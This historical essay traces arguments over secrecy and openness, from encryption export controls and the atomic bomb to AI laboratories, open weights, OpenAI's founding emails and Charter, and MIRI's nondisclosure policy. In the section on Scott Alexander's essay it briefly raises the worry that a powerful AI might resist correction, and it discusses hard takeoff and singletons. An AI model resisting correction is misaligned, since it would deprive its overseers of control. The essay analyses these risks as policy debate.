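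*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a 1996 National Research Council report, recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption. It advised the government to relax export controls gradually, starting with easy approval for 56-bit DES, and to try key escrow in its own offices first. It also recommended helping the police and intelligence agencies develop other ways to collect information. The committee wanted to keep some export controls because it thought they still delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, which gave the National Security Agency time to adapt.

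The Clinton administration loosened export controls gradually. Late in 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control, and offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a form of key escrow. In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger products to banks, insurers and some other customers.

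Foreign products made even these limits difficult to defend. In 1999 researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The count did not measure quality or sales, but a foreign buyer who wanted strong encryption could find it, and American firms complained that they were losing sales with no benefit to national security. In December 1998 the United States had persuaded 32 other countries to keep some controls on strong encryption, but several had little enthusiasm for enforcing the agreement. Within months France relaxed its domestic restrictions and Germany declared that its citizens should be free to use strong ciphers.

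Software companies, banks and civil liberties groups lobbied together in Washington. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill that would have removed most export controls. A lawsuit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein could also have overturned the rules. In September the White House gave way, and the Commerce Department published new regulations on 14 January 2000.

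Under the new rules, companies could export encryption products with keys of any length to private customers almost anywhere, after a single technical review by the government. They could also sell mass-market products to foreign governments. People who published their source code on the internet only had to notify the department. Exporters still needed a licence to sell more specialised products to most foreign governments, and sales to embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea, were still banned.

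### What the Agency lost and what it kept

The Agency could no longer limit the strength of commercial ciphers, and it never obtained the legal power over private research that Inman had wanted. The government had also abandoned key escrow for the public.

The NSA still kept its own ciphers and codebreaking methods secret, and export reviews still let officials examine many new products before foreigners could buy them. Corrigan-Gibbs points to two further sources of influence, research money and the standards process. The Office of Naval Research had promised Inman that it would coordinate its grants with the NSA, and manufacturers are reluctant to use a cipher that NIST has not approved.

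The Agency also benefited from users' mistakes. Hellman observed that people with strong ciphers often choose bad keys or make other errors that an intelligence service can exploit. Inman recalled that foreigners adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, so intelligence suffered less than he had feared. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. The Agency's forecast of harm therefore seems too pessimistic for the first decades, although its own restrictions may have contributed to the slow adoption.

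Inman's priorities had changed by 2014. After the theft of design information for the F-35 fighter, he said that if he faced the same decision again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could make their ciphers available to protect companies as well as the government.

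## The case for openness

People who opposed keeping a powerful technology in a few hands have made three arguments. One is that secrecy will fail and leave a government that relies on it unprepared. Another is that secrecy frightens rivals into hurrying to build the same thing. Some have also argued that nobody should have sole control of a powerful technology, even if they could keep it secret forever.

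These claims lead to different policies. Someone who thinks only that secrecy will fail may still welcome a few years' delay. Someone who worries about frightened rivals will want governments to be open with each other, but may not mind if the public knows much less. Only the claim about sole control is a reason to give many people the technology itself.

### A few years at most

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote a secret report for the Secretary of War's advisers. James Franck, a physicist who had left Germany in 1933, chaired the group. It included Leo Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy in 1939. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could not protect the United States "for more than a few years".

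The Franck Report noted that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and could retrace the American work. The British already knew nearly everything except some of the engineering. After the war, the Manhattan Project's scientists would scatter to universities and keep working on closely related problems. The United States also couldn't count on monopolizing uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had some. The report estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

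The Soviet test came four years later, so the committee's forecast was good, although it considered only what Soviet scientists could do on their own and did not account for spies. Stalin had learned of the British bomb research by September 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), and Roosevelt knew by September 1943 that Soviet espionage had reached the Manhattan Project.

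The best reply to this argument is in the Franck Report itself. If international control proved impossible, the committee wrote, the United States should delay the arms race for as long as it could, because its lead would grow in the meantime. The committee expected American plants to have produced a substantial stockpile within five or six years. Until somebody saw a bomb explode, other countries would have to decide whether to spend enormous sums without knowing that one would work. The committee added that Congress would have to pay for a large programme without being shown a result. If Congress refused, leaks might start the race while the United States was making no progress.

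### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the best-known argument that secrecy would frighten rivals. After he escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, British officials in London told him about the bomb project. He expected it to succeed, and he knew enough about the Soviet Union to doubt that the wartime alliance would last.

In July 1944 Bohr set out his reasoning in a memorandum for President Roosevelt, which he later quoted at length in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). The project had turned out smaller than anyone might have expected, and its scientists kept finding easier ways to make the explosive material, so other countries would be able to follow. A secret competition would create a permanent danger that would outlast any advantage the United States gained. Governments could prevent that competition only if they let each other see their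 industrial and military preparations, and none would agree to this without a guarantee of its own security. Bohr therefore thought the Americans and British should approach the Soviet Union early, while they could still do so as friends, because an offer made once the bomb was ready would look like a threat.

Bohr had already tried to persuade Churchill. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, feared that Bohr would fail because of his vagueness and "inarticulate whisper". The meeting, on 16 May 1944, went badly. According to Aaserud, in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Churchill was busy with the invasion of France and spent the time discussing other matters with his science adviser. Roosevelt was much warmer when he met Bohr on 26 August, and promised to raise the idea with Churchill.

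The two leaders met in September and turned it down. The note they initialled at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, printed as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* after the British code name for the project, rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed". It also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians. Churchill wrote that Bohr ought to be confined. Bohr had received a letter from Peter Kapitza, a physicist in Moscow, inviting him to work there, and he had discussed the bomb with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge who had no clearance. But the British Secret Service had helped him draft his refusal to Kapitza. Bush recorded in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and Groves saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about the more secret matters.

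In lectures that The New York Review of Books printed in 1964, Oppenheimer explained that Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk privately to Stalin about the future. The public would hear about the bomb only if the two sides reached an understanding and the bomb worked. The plan did not require anyone to publish a bomb design. Bohr's second memorandum, in March 1945, set out the long-term aims of universal access to scientific discoveries and international control over every major industrial and military enterprise. Governments would have given up most of their military secrets, but together and under supervision.

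In 1950, after the Soviet test, Bohr made his case publicly in the open letter. He now thought openness had to come before any agreement on controls, and that the Baruch Plan had not emphasized it enough. Two years earlier he had told the American Secretary of State that offering full mutual openness would do good even if the Soviet Union refused, because a government that refused would seem afraid to let outsiders look.

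Like Bohr, Franck and his colleagues worried about distrust. They doubted that a country that had secretly built the bomb and used it without warning could persuade others that it wanted to abolish it. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They also feared that secrecy and a growing stockpile might tempt a weaker rival to strike first.

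The main objection to Bohr's plan is that Stalin would not have cooperated. Oppenheimer admired Bohr and regretted that nobody had tried his approach, but he wrote that nothing he knew of Stalin gave "any shred of hope" that it would have worked. If Stalin had already decided to build a bomb, a friendly warning would not have stopped him. But a warning would have revealed little, since Soviet spies had already told him about the project. He also knew that his allies were hiding it from him, so the secrecy created distrust without keeping him ignorant. Even at Potsdam in July 1945, President Truman mentioned to him only that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

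Something closer to Bohr's plan happened forty years later. The physicist Frank von Hippel told the Open World Conference (2025) how Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser on arms control, opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. Von Hippel thinks this helped end the arms race. But Gorbachev wanted to end it anyway, so the episode is stronger evidence that openness can help willing governments reach agreement than that it can win over a hostile one.

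### Ciphers that do not depend on secrecy

Cryptographers also had reasons to distrust secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born language teacher in Paris, published a set of rules for military ciphers. One was that an army should come to no harm if the enemy obtained its cipher system. Many people handle a cipher machine, so the enemy will probably get hold of one. The army can change a key in minutes, but replacing every machine may take years. Messages should therefore be safe as long as the key is secret.

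Kerckhoffs's rule is that designers should assume an enemy knows the system. It does not require them to publish the system, and the NSA kept its own designs secret as an extra precaution. Academic cryptographers had another reason to publish, since outsiders might find flaws the designers had missed.

DES, the American civilian encryption standard of 1977, was only partly open. The government published the cipher but not the reasons for some of its design. Whitfield Diffie had suspected trouble since 1974, when a colleague told him that an IBM cipher was about to become a national standard. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalled thinking that the NSA would not want a cipher it could not read, but would be badly embarrassed if caught endorsing a weak one. When the proposal appeared in March 1975, he concluded that the basic design might be sound but the key was too short.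 He first estimated that a machine costing $650 million could find a key in a week. He and Martin Hellman then lowered the estimate to $20 million and a day.

The government's technical experts disagreed. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) summarised a meeting of 42 people from government, industry and universities in September 1976. An earlier workshop had estimated that a key-finding machine would cost at least $72 million and thought nobody could finish one before 1990. One participant estimated $200 million, with delivery in 1981 at the earliest, and believed that nobody would ever build it. Most of those present thought that a 56-bit key was adequate for business use at the time and that anyone who needed more could encrypt twice.

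Others at the workshop claimed the cost would fall tenfold every five years. At that rate, even a machine that cost $200 million in 1981 would have cost $200,000 by 1996. Deep Crack, the machine that broke DES in 1998, cost about that much, though it was slower than the one Diffie and Hellman had imagined. Diffie pointed out that anyone who had kept copies of old DES messages could now read them.

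Diffie and Hellman were right about the key length, but the suspicion about the hidden design criteria has held up less well. One analyst at the workshop said that the structure of the cipher's substitution tables, which scramble the data, resembled one that could hide a trapdoor, a secret shortcut for whoever knew about it. IBM's designer said there was no trapdoor, and that some of the criteria happened to match classified ones. As far as anyone has discovered since, he was telling the truth, but users in 1977 had to take his word for it.

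### Why a cipher is unlike a bomb

Hellman explained the need for public research in a 1977 memo to Stanford's lawyer, which Corrigan-Gibbs describes. He accepted that secret cryptography had been enormously useful in the Second World War. But companies had since begun to keep and send their records by computer, and poor commercial ciphers put their money and people's privacy at risk. He also raised what he called the remote possibility of police-state surveillance by computer. He thought weak civilian cryptography threatened national security as well. Diffie and Hellman wrote in 1978 that the Russians were already using their Washington embassy to intercept unprotected telephone calls, including calls to the Capitol, and using computers to pick out the interesting ones.

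Inman, the NSA's director, was puzzled at first. He recalled that almost nobody except governments and drug dealers was buying encryption. After visiting researchers in California, he understood that they were trying to protect commercial computers, a problem his agency had not yet noticed.

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. If a million more people encrypt their messages, they become harder to rob or spy on and their neighbours are no less safe from attack, whereas a country that acquires an atomic bomb puts its neighbours in more danger. Encryption does hurt people indirectly when it hides a murderer's plans from the police, and the NSA could lose intelligence that saves lives. But these losses build up gradually, and investigators can look for other evidence. No single user can destroy a city with encryption, so anyone who wants to restrict it has to show that many small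 losses outweigh many small gains.

Hellman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that he had made his decision in the heat of the dispute, listening to his ego instead of asking what was right. A documentary about the atomic scientists, who had kept working after Germany's defeat, made him see the danger in this. He still thought he would have done most of the same things, but with another technology the same way of thinking could have led to something as bad as nuclear weapons.

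### Source code in court

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it, and officials told him he did, because the program was a munition under the export rules. He sued in 1995 with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which gave American courts a chance to decide whether publishing a cipher was a constitutional right.

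Bernstein argued that cryptographers explain their ideas to each other in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Requiring him to get a licence was therefore, he said, censorship before publication, which American courts seldom allow. The government replied that it was regulating the code's function rather than the ideas it expressed, because anyone could use Snuffle to encrypt messages on a computer. The rules were awkward to defend because they let people export source code printed in a book but restricted the same code on a disk.

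Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein in 1996, and again in 1997 after the Commerce Department took over the rules. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed, two to one. The majority objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline, and provided no proper court review. The dissenting judge thought that encryption source code was mostly a tool.

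The victory did not last as a precedent, because the appeals court withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the hearing. Bernstein challenged the remaining rules, and Judge Patel dismissed the case in 2003 after the government assured the court that it would not enforce the disputed provisions against him. In 2000, another federal appeals court held in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger that the Constitution protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

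### Many AIs against one

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 in a short post, *Introducing OpenAI*. They wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The laboratory would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. (The founders' private emails were more guarded.)

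Two of the founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained the reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy on the same day. Musk said that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. Altman compared AI users to people in general, who are mostly good and together restrain the bad ones. He thought many AIs were more likely to stop an occasional villain than to leave the world at the mercy of one enormously powerful system.

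Bohr wanted rivals to inspect each other's work, but OpenAI's founders went further and wanted everyone to have the technology. Their argument works only if most users mean well, which is plausible, and can stop those who don't, which depends on what the technology can do. A thousand honest people with good locks can keep out one burglar, but they can do much less against one person with an untreatable contagious disease. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that month, in *Should AI Be Open?*, that publication would also help careless developers, who could use everything a careful laboratory had learned, skip the safety work and finish first.

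### Open weights

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the most prominent corporate case for open weights in July 2024, when the company released its Llama 3.1 models. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he wrote that customers wanted to adapt models, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. He argued that many people could examine an open model for faults, and that closing models would not keep them from hostile governments, whose spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. He expected large institutions to hold smaller wrongdoers in check by running the same models on far more computers.

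Zuckerberg acknowledged that publishing model weights suited Meta, which did not make its money by selling access to models and disliked depending on Apple's platform. His safety argument differs from the one OpenAI's founders had made. If big institutions keep order because they have more computers, as he argued, publishing the weights leaves much of the power with them.

Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta released Llama's successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without public weights. In August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models, as the Hindustan Times reported.

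The argument no longer depends on Meta, because Chinese and other developers also publish capable models, even if these trail the best closed ones. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restriction may move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and nine of those offer none of the specialised chips that AI needs. Governments without such chips cannot train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one and adapt it. Gomes expects governments that lose this option to turn to informal channels or foreign suppliers, where regulators see less. As evidence that demand persists under a ban, he cites a smuggling network, broken up by American prosecutors, that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted chips in about eight months.

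Gomes also observes that keeping weights private does not remove the danger of tampering. Researchers stripped the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, through the company's own service for customising models. But OpenAI can still inspect what its customers submit and close their accounts, which weakens the comparison with open models. To govern open models, Gomes wants chips that can prove what they are running and an international body loosely modelled on the nuclear inspectorate.

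### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares two policies. Nonproliferation means trying to limit who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open weights. Resilience means accepting that some people will misuse it and trying to limit the harm they can do.

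Some advocates of openness doubted that nonproliferation could work, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. They also thought nonproliferation could make society more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to supply AI, thousands of hospitals, banks and offices will depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model will affect all its users. The companies will also have more power and less competition.

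Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate a better defence with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. A request for a model to write a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or a salesman, since the harmful part is in the link. Email filters and web browsers can check the link, whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to strengthen such defences, along with incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also suggested using AI to find software flaws before attackers do.

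Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where defenders can repair the damage and improve their methods after each attack. It is harder to apply to a new disease, which could kill many people before anyone had a vaccine. They would answer that governments need defences against disease anyway, since someone might make a pathogen without AI. That is true, but it does not show that the defences will be ready in time. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave time to adapt. They acknowledge that people who expect superintelligence soon will want nearly the opposite policy, and that a compromise may not satisfy both sides.

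### Bostrom's objection

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, examined this conflict in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness was mostly good in the short term, because more people could use each discovery and nobody had to repeat the work. But he worried about the period just before someone builds a very advanced AI.

Suppose a laboratory is two years ahead of its nearest rival and needs one year to make its system safe. It can take the year and still finish first. If it has published its methods, its lead may be only three months, and it must then either skip most of the safety work or let someone else win. Its rivals face the same choice. Openness therefore makes sole control by one group less likely, as OpenAI's founders had hoped, but it also makes it more likely that whoever finishes first has neglected safety.

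Bostrom saw a case for some kinds of openness. Sharing safety methods helps every developer avoid accidents, and being open about goals may reassure other developers. He was more doubtful about publishing source code and scientific results, and possibly about revealing how capable a system was. Bohr had wanted rivals to have that last kind of knowledge because he thought they would otherwise fear the worst. But a laboratory that learns it is only three months behind may speed up.

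## The early AGI laboratories' case for a trusted developer

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the first companies to set out to build AGI, all thought it mattered a great deal who built it first. Each group believed it would be more careful, or fairer, than whoever would otherwise do so. Here, a "trusted developer" means a laboratory that makes this claim about itself. OpenAI's founders made the claim even while promising to share their research. The idea came from writers who had no laboratory, about ten years before DeepMind was founded.

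### One careful team

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) expected that an AI able to improve its own design might very quickly go far beyond the human level. He thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a system by force, so its designers would have to give it the right goals before it became powerful. He wrote that the future of humanity was at stake. In the policy chapter he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (not building the technology at all), and a plus sign beside selective support, which meant backing the projects that took the problem seriously.

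His institute hoped to be one of those projects, with a small team of exceptional programmers. In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky addressed the obvious objection that a handful of programmers had no right to impose their morals on everyone else. He proposed that they build an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, and then act on that. He hoped this would also give other groups less reason to fight over who wrote the program. He worried less about terrorists than about well-meaning researchers with venture capital who had never considered the problem, because the researchers were more likely to finish first and the result would be just as bad.

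Yudkowsky's scheme would limit what the team could do with its power, but only if the team followed it. Everyone else would have to trust the programmers' skill as well as their intentions, since a coding mistake could be as harmful as a selfish choice.

Such a project might lead to what Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine.

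A singleton could stop arms races because it would have no rivals. It could also keep a small elite from using a decisive invention against everybody else. But Bostrom warned that civilisation would have no fallback if the singleton went bad. When a single country goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and its citizens can see that others live better. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and might last for ever if it had good enough surveillance.

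Bostrom thought that a singleton would probably form eventually, though he did not say that anyone should create one. One could form if somebody gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop others from catching up. General Groves had suggested much the same about atomic weapons in 1946. Bostrom also thought that wider use of cryptography might make some kinds of singleton harder to form.

### DeepMind and the secluded research centre

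Demis Hassabis, a London chess prodigy who had designed computer games and studied neuroscience, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg connected him to a circle that included Yudkowsky. That year Hassabis went to the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky's institute had helped start, and met Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first important investor.

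Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography based on more than thirty hours of interviews with Hassabis, gives the fullest account of what he hoped for. A passage quoted in a LessWrong *Book review* says that Hassabis was never one of the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on making superintelligence safely. Mallaby likens this to Los Alamos and to the secret space station in the science fiction novel *Ender's Game*. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recalled Hassabis making the atomic comparison himself, saying that Szilard had thought of the chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing outside DeepMind's first office and that DeepMind was the new Manhattan Project.

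A single team is different from a singleton. If all the best researchers work together, they have nobody to race and can spend as long as they like on safety. They could in principle hand their finished work to an elected government. But a team that finished far ahead of any rival would also have the kind of lead that Bostrom thought could produce a singleton, so what it plans to do afterwards matters a great deal.

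The single team needed nearly every leading researcher to join, much as Szilard's 1939 plan had needed every capable laboratory to keep quiet. It also needed money. Thiel's partners wanted to know what the product was, and in early 2014 Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google for £400 million, partly because Google had the computers. Musk had tried to buy it too. To people who distrusted Google, a single team inside the company looked like a corporate monopoly on AGI. Musk and Altman set up OpenAI as a competitor in 2015, after Musk heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its short-lived safety board. Mallaby writes that believers in the singleton saw OpenAI's founding as the biblical Fall.

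Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer was not convinced, and pointed out that countries more hostile to each other than today's had cooperated on nuclear weapons.

### What the founders of OpenAI wrote to each other in 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the email from the court file.

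In his email, Altman assumes that somebody will build the technology regardless and that his group will handle it better, two of the premises that any case for a trusted group needs. He gave no argument for the second, and Musk did not ask for one when he replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

In June Altman sent a fuller plan, which appears in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would keep discussing which work to publish. Musk answered, "Agree on all". In November Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger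 humanity.

Before they announced OpenAI in December as a laboratory that would share its work, the founders had planned for a small group with the power to withhold technology. The announcement was not necessarily dishonest, since it only said they would strongly encourage publication. Openness also helped with recruitment, because academic researchers like to publish. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people.

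### Alexander's two doctors

Scott Alexander replied to OpenAI in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* on 17 December 2015, six days after the launch. An interviewer had asked Musk and Altman about a Dr Evil who might use their AI for wicked ends, and Alexander complained that they were worrying about the wrong thing. He thought humanity would be lucky if anybody at all could control the first superintelligence.

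Alexander was more afraid of Dr Amoral, who has no wicked plans but wants to finish first and does little testing. His competitor, Dr Good, will test for as many years as it takes. Dr Amoral wins any fair race, so Dr Good can win only with much better researchers, and publishing their findings would give that advantage away. Alexander concluded that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the speed of AI development.

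This argument depends on a hard takeoff, a jump from feeble to overwhelming ability over perhaps a few weeks. Alexander argued for one by analogy with evolution. By his figures, it took twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, then only tens of thousands to get to people with nuclear weapons. A few biological changes, such as a bigger brain, seemed to have been enough, and a programmer can enlarge a simulated brain by changing a number. The analogy is suggestive, but much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from people passing on knowledge while their brains hardly changed, so it doesn't tell us much about how fast a larger brain would improve by itself.

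Alexander's argument also depends on AI being hard to control. After years of work, Google Maps still occasionally sent drivers towards cliffs, but Google could correct it. An AI more powerful than its makers might resist correction. Tests on a weak version might not reveal how a much stronger one would behave.

Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made most sense if progress was slow and control was easy, because many people would then have similar systems. If progress was sudden and control was easy, Dr Evil would be a real danger, which was another reason not to publish. He said much less about the case where progress was slow and control was hard. Outsiders could then help find faults while the systems were still weak, but careless people would also be running faulty systems.

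Alexander's treatment of monopoly is the weakest part of the essay. He expected governments to break up or regulate an AI company that became too strong, and he thought that even a world ruled by Google would be far better than extinction. That comparison is fair only if the chance of extinction is reasonably high. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. Every laboratory would also claim to be Dr Good, and Alexander gave no way to tell which one was.

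### An hour of email on 2 January 2016

Hassabis had read Alexander's essay and sent it to Musk. Hassabis wrote that he had seen the interviews praising open-source AI and presumed Musk realised that openness would not magically solve the safety problem. He said there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and asked Musk to respond to them.

Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within an hour, summarising Alexander's argument without disputing it. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for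 recruitment purposes. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

These messages are public because Musk later sued OpenAI, and the two sides chose most of what was released first. In a March post about the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever to show that Musk had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing AGI. The quotation in the main text ended just before the words about recruitment, but a note reproduced the whole email. Musk's case made other messages public, including some in which Sutskever and Brockman questioned Altman's motives, as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reported. In December, OpenAI (2024) responded with a second post of selected messages about Musk's demands for control. Early versions hid Hassabis's name, which appears in a court exhibit printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

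The emails are genuine and show what the founders were willing to write down, but they are poor evidence of how often the founders discussed secrecy or what they told each other in person. The published exchange contains no reply from Altman or Brockman.

### Sutskever's reasoning as premises

Sutskever's reply was only a few lines long. Written out, his reasoning has three stated premises and one that he left unstated:

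1. AI will go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly.
2. Safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI.
3. Someone unscrupulous has, or will get, an overwhelming amount of hardware.
4. That person lacks the necessary ideas and would not soon get them elsewhere.

If all four are true, publication helps the least careful builder with a big enough computer, and nobody has time to correct the result.

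If AI instead improves gradually, an unsafe system will probably do limited damage at first, and people with similar systems will have time to respond. Openness could still do harm, because a model well short of AGI might help somebody make a weapon, but the case for secrecy would then rest on the risk of that misuse. In 2026 Mallaby described the leading companies' models as very close to each other, which is not what one would expect after a sudden takeoff, though Sutskever was talking about a stage that may still lie ahead.

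If safe AI were as easy to build as unsafe AI, Dr Amoral would save no time by being careless. A laboratory could publish its safety methods and expect rivals to use them, since doing so would take no extra effort. Publication would still help people who wanted to cause harm, but that was not Alexander and Sutskever's main concern.

The claim about an unscrupulous builder is harder to assess, because the laboratories suspected each other. In January 2016 Google was the obvious owner of overwhelming hardware, and the warning had come from the head of DeepMind, its own AGI laboratory. Seven weeks later Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". If everyone with enough hardware is careful, secrecy only makes them repeat each other's work. Publishing is safe as long as nobody has enough hardware, but the papers will still be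 available when computers are cheaper.

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. He wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. If he was right about the scale, the builders to worry about would be a few big organisations that could hire their own good researchers.

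Sutskever's own emails give mixed support to this unstated premise. In February 2016 he told Musk that AI was waiting for key ideas and that massive computer clusters mattered less, which is a good reason to keep ideas secret. In July 2017 he wrote that neural networks had been right all along but had needed modern hardware, and that with enough of it researchers would probably find the right algorithms. A rival with enough hardware could then manage without OpenAI's papers, so controlling hardware would matter more than keeping ideas secret. In the same email he proposed that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", though eighteen months earlier he had worried about somebody else having one.

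Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that a laboratory near AGI should not publish its methods, not that OpenAI should be the laboratory that builds AGI. The case for OpenAI also depends on Altman's claim that its founders would do better than Google, and the founders soon had doubts about each other. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his proposed company structure could give him absolute control of AGI, even though the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship".

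### The Charter

OpenAI disclosed some of its plan to become less open. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that giving away research was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. The laboratory made this a formal policy in its Charter, published on 9 April 2018.

OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said that OpenAI published most of its research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future and to make sharing work on safety, policy and standards more important. The founders' 2015 announcement had spoken of distributing AI as evenly as possible. The Charter promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that would "unduly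 concentrate power". People outside the laboratory would receive the benefits but not necessarily the technology.

Critics had argued, as *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* did, that a second safety-minded laboratory would only give DeepMind someone to race. The Charter acknowledged that a race in the late stages of AGI development might leave no time for safety precautions, and it made an unusual promise. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

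OpenAI's promise to assist a rival could in theory have recreated Hassabis's single team at the last moment, when it would matter most. But the promise bound only OpenAI, and OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was value-aligned. Its founders had started the laboratory because they did not trust the obvious candidate. OpenAI would also need to know how far the rival had got. That becomes harder as laboratories publish less, so the Charter's two promises work against each other.

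The Charter said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, and that advocating safety and good policy would not be enough. A trusted developer that fell behind would also have no leading technology to withhold.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

MIRI went further than OpenAI in November 2018, when its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publishing them would have a particular safety benefit.

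Soares gave two main reasons. MIRI was trying to understand intelligent systems well enough to make them safe, and a real discovery about how they work might also help people build more powerful ones. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each new idea was safe to make public.

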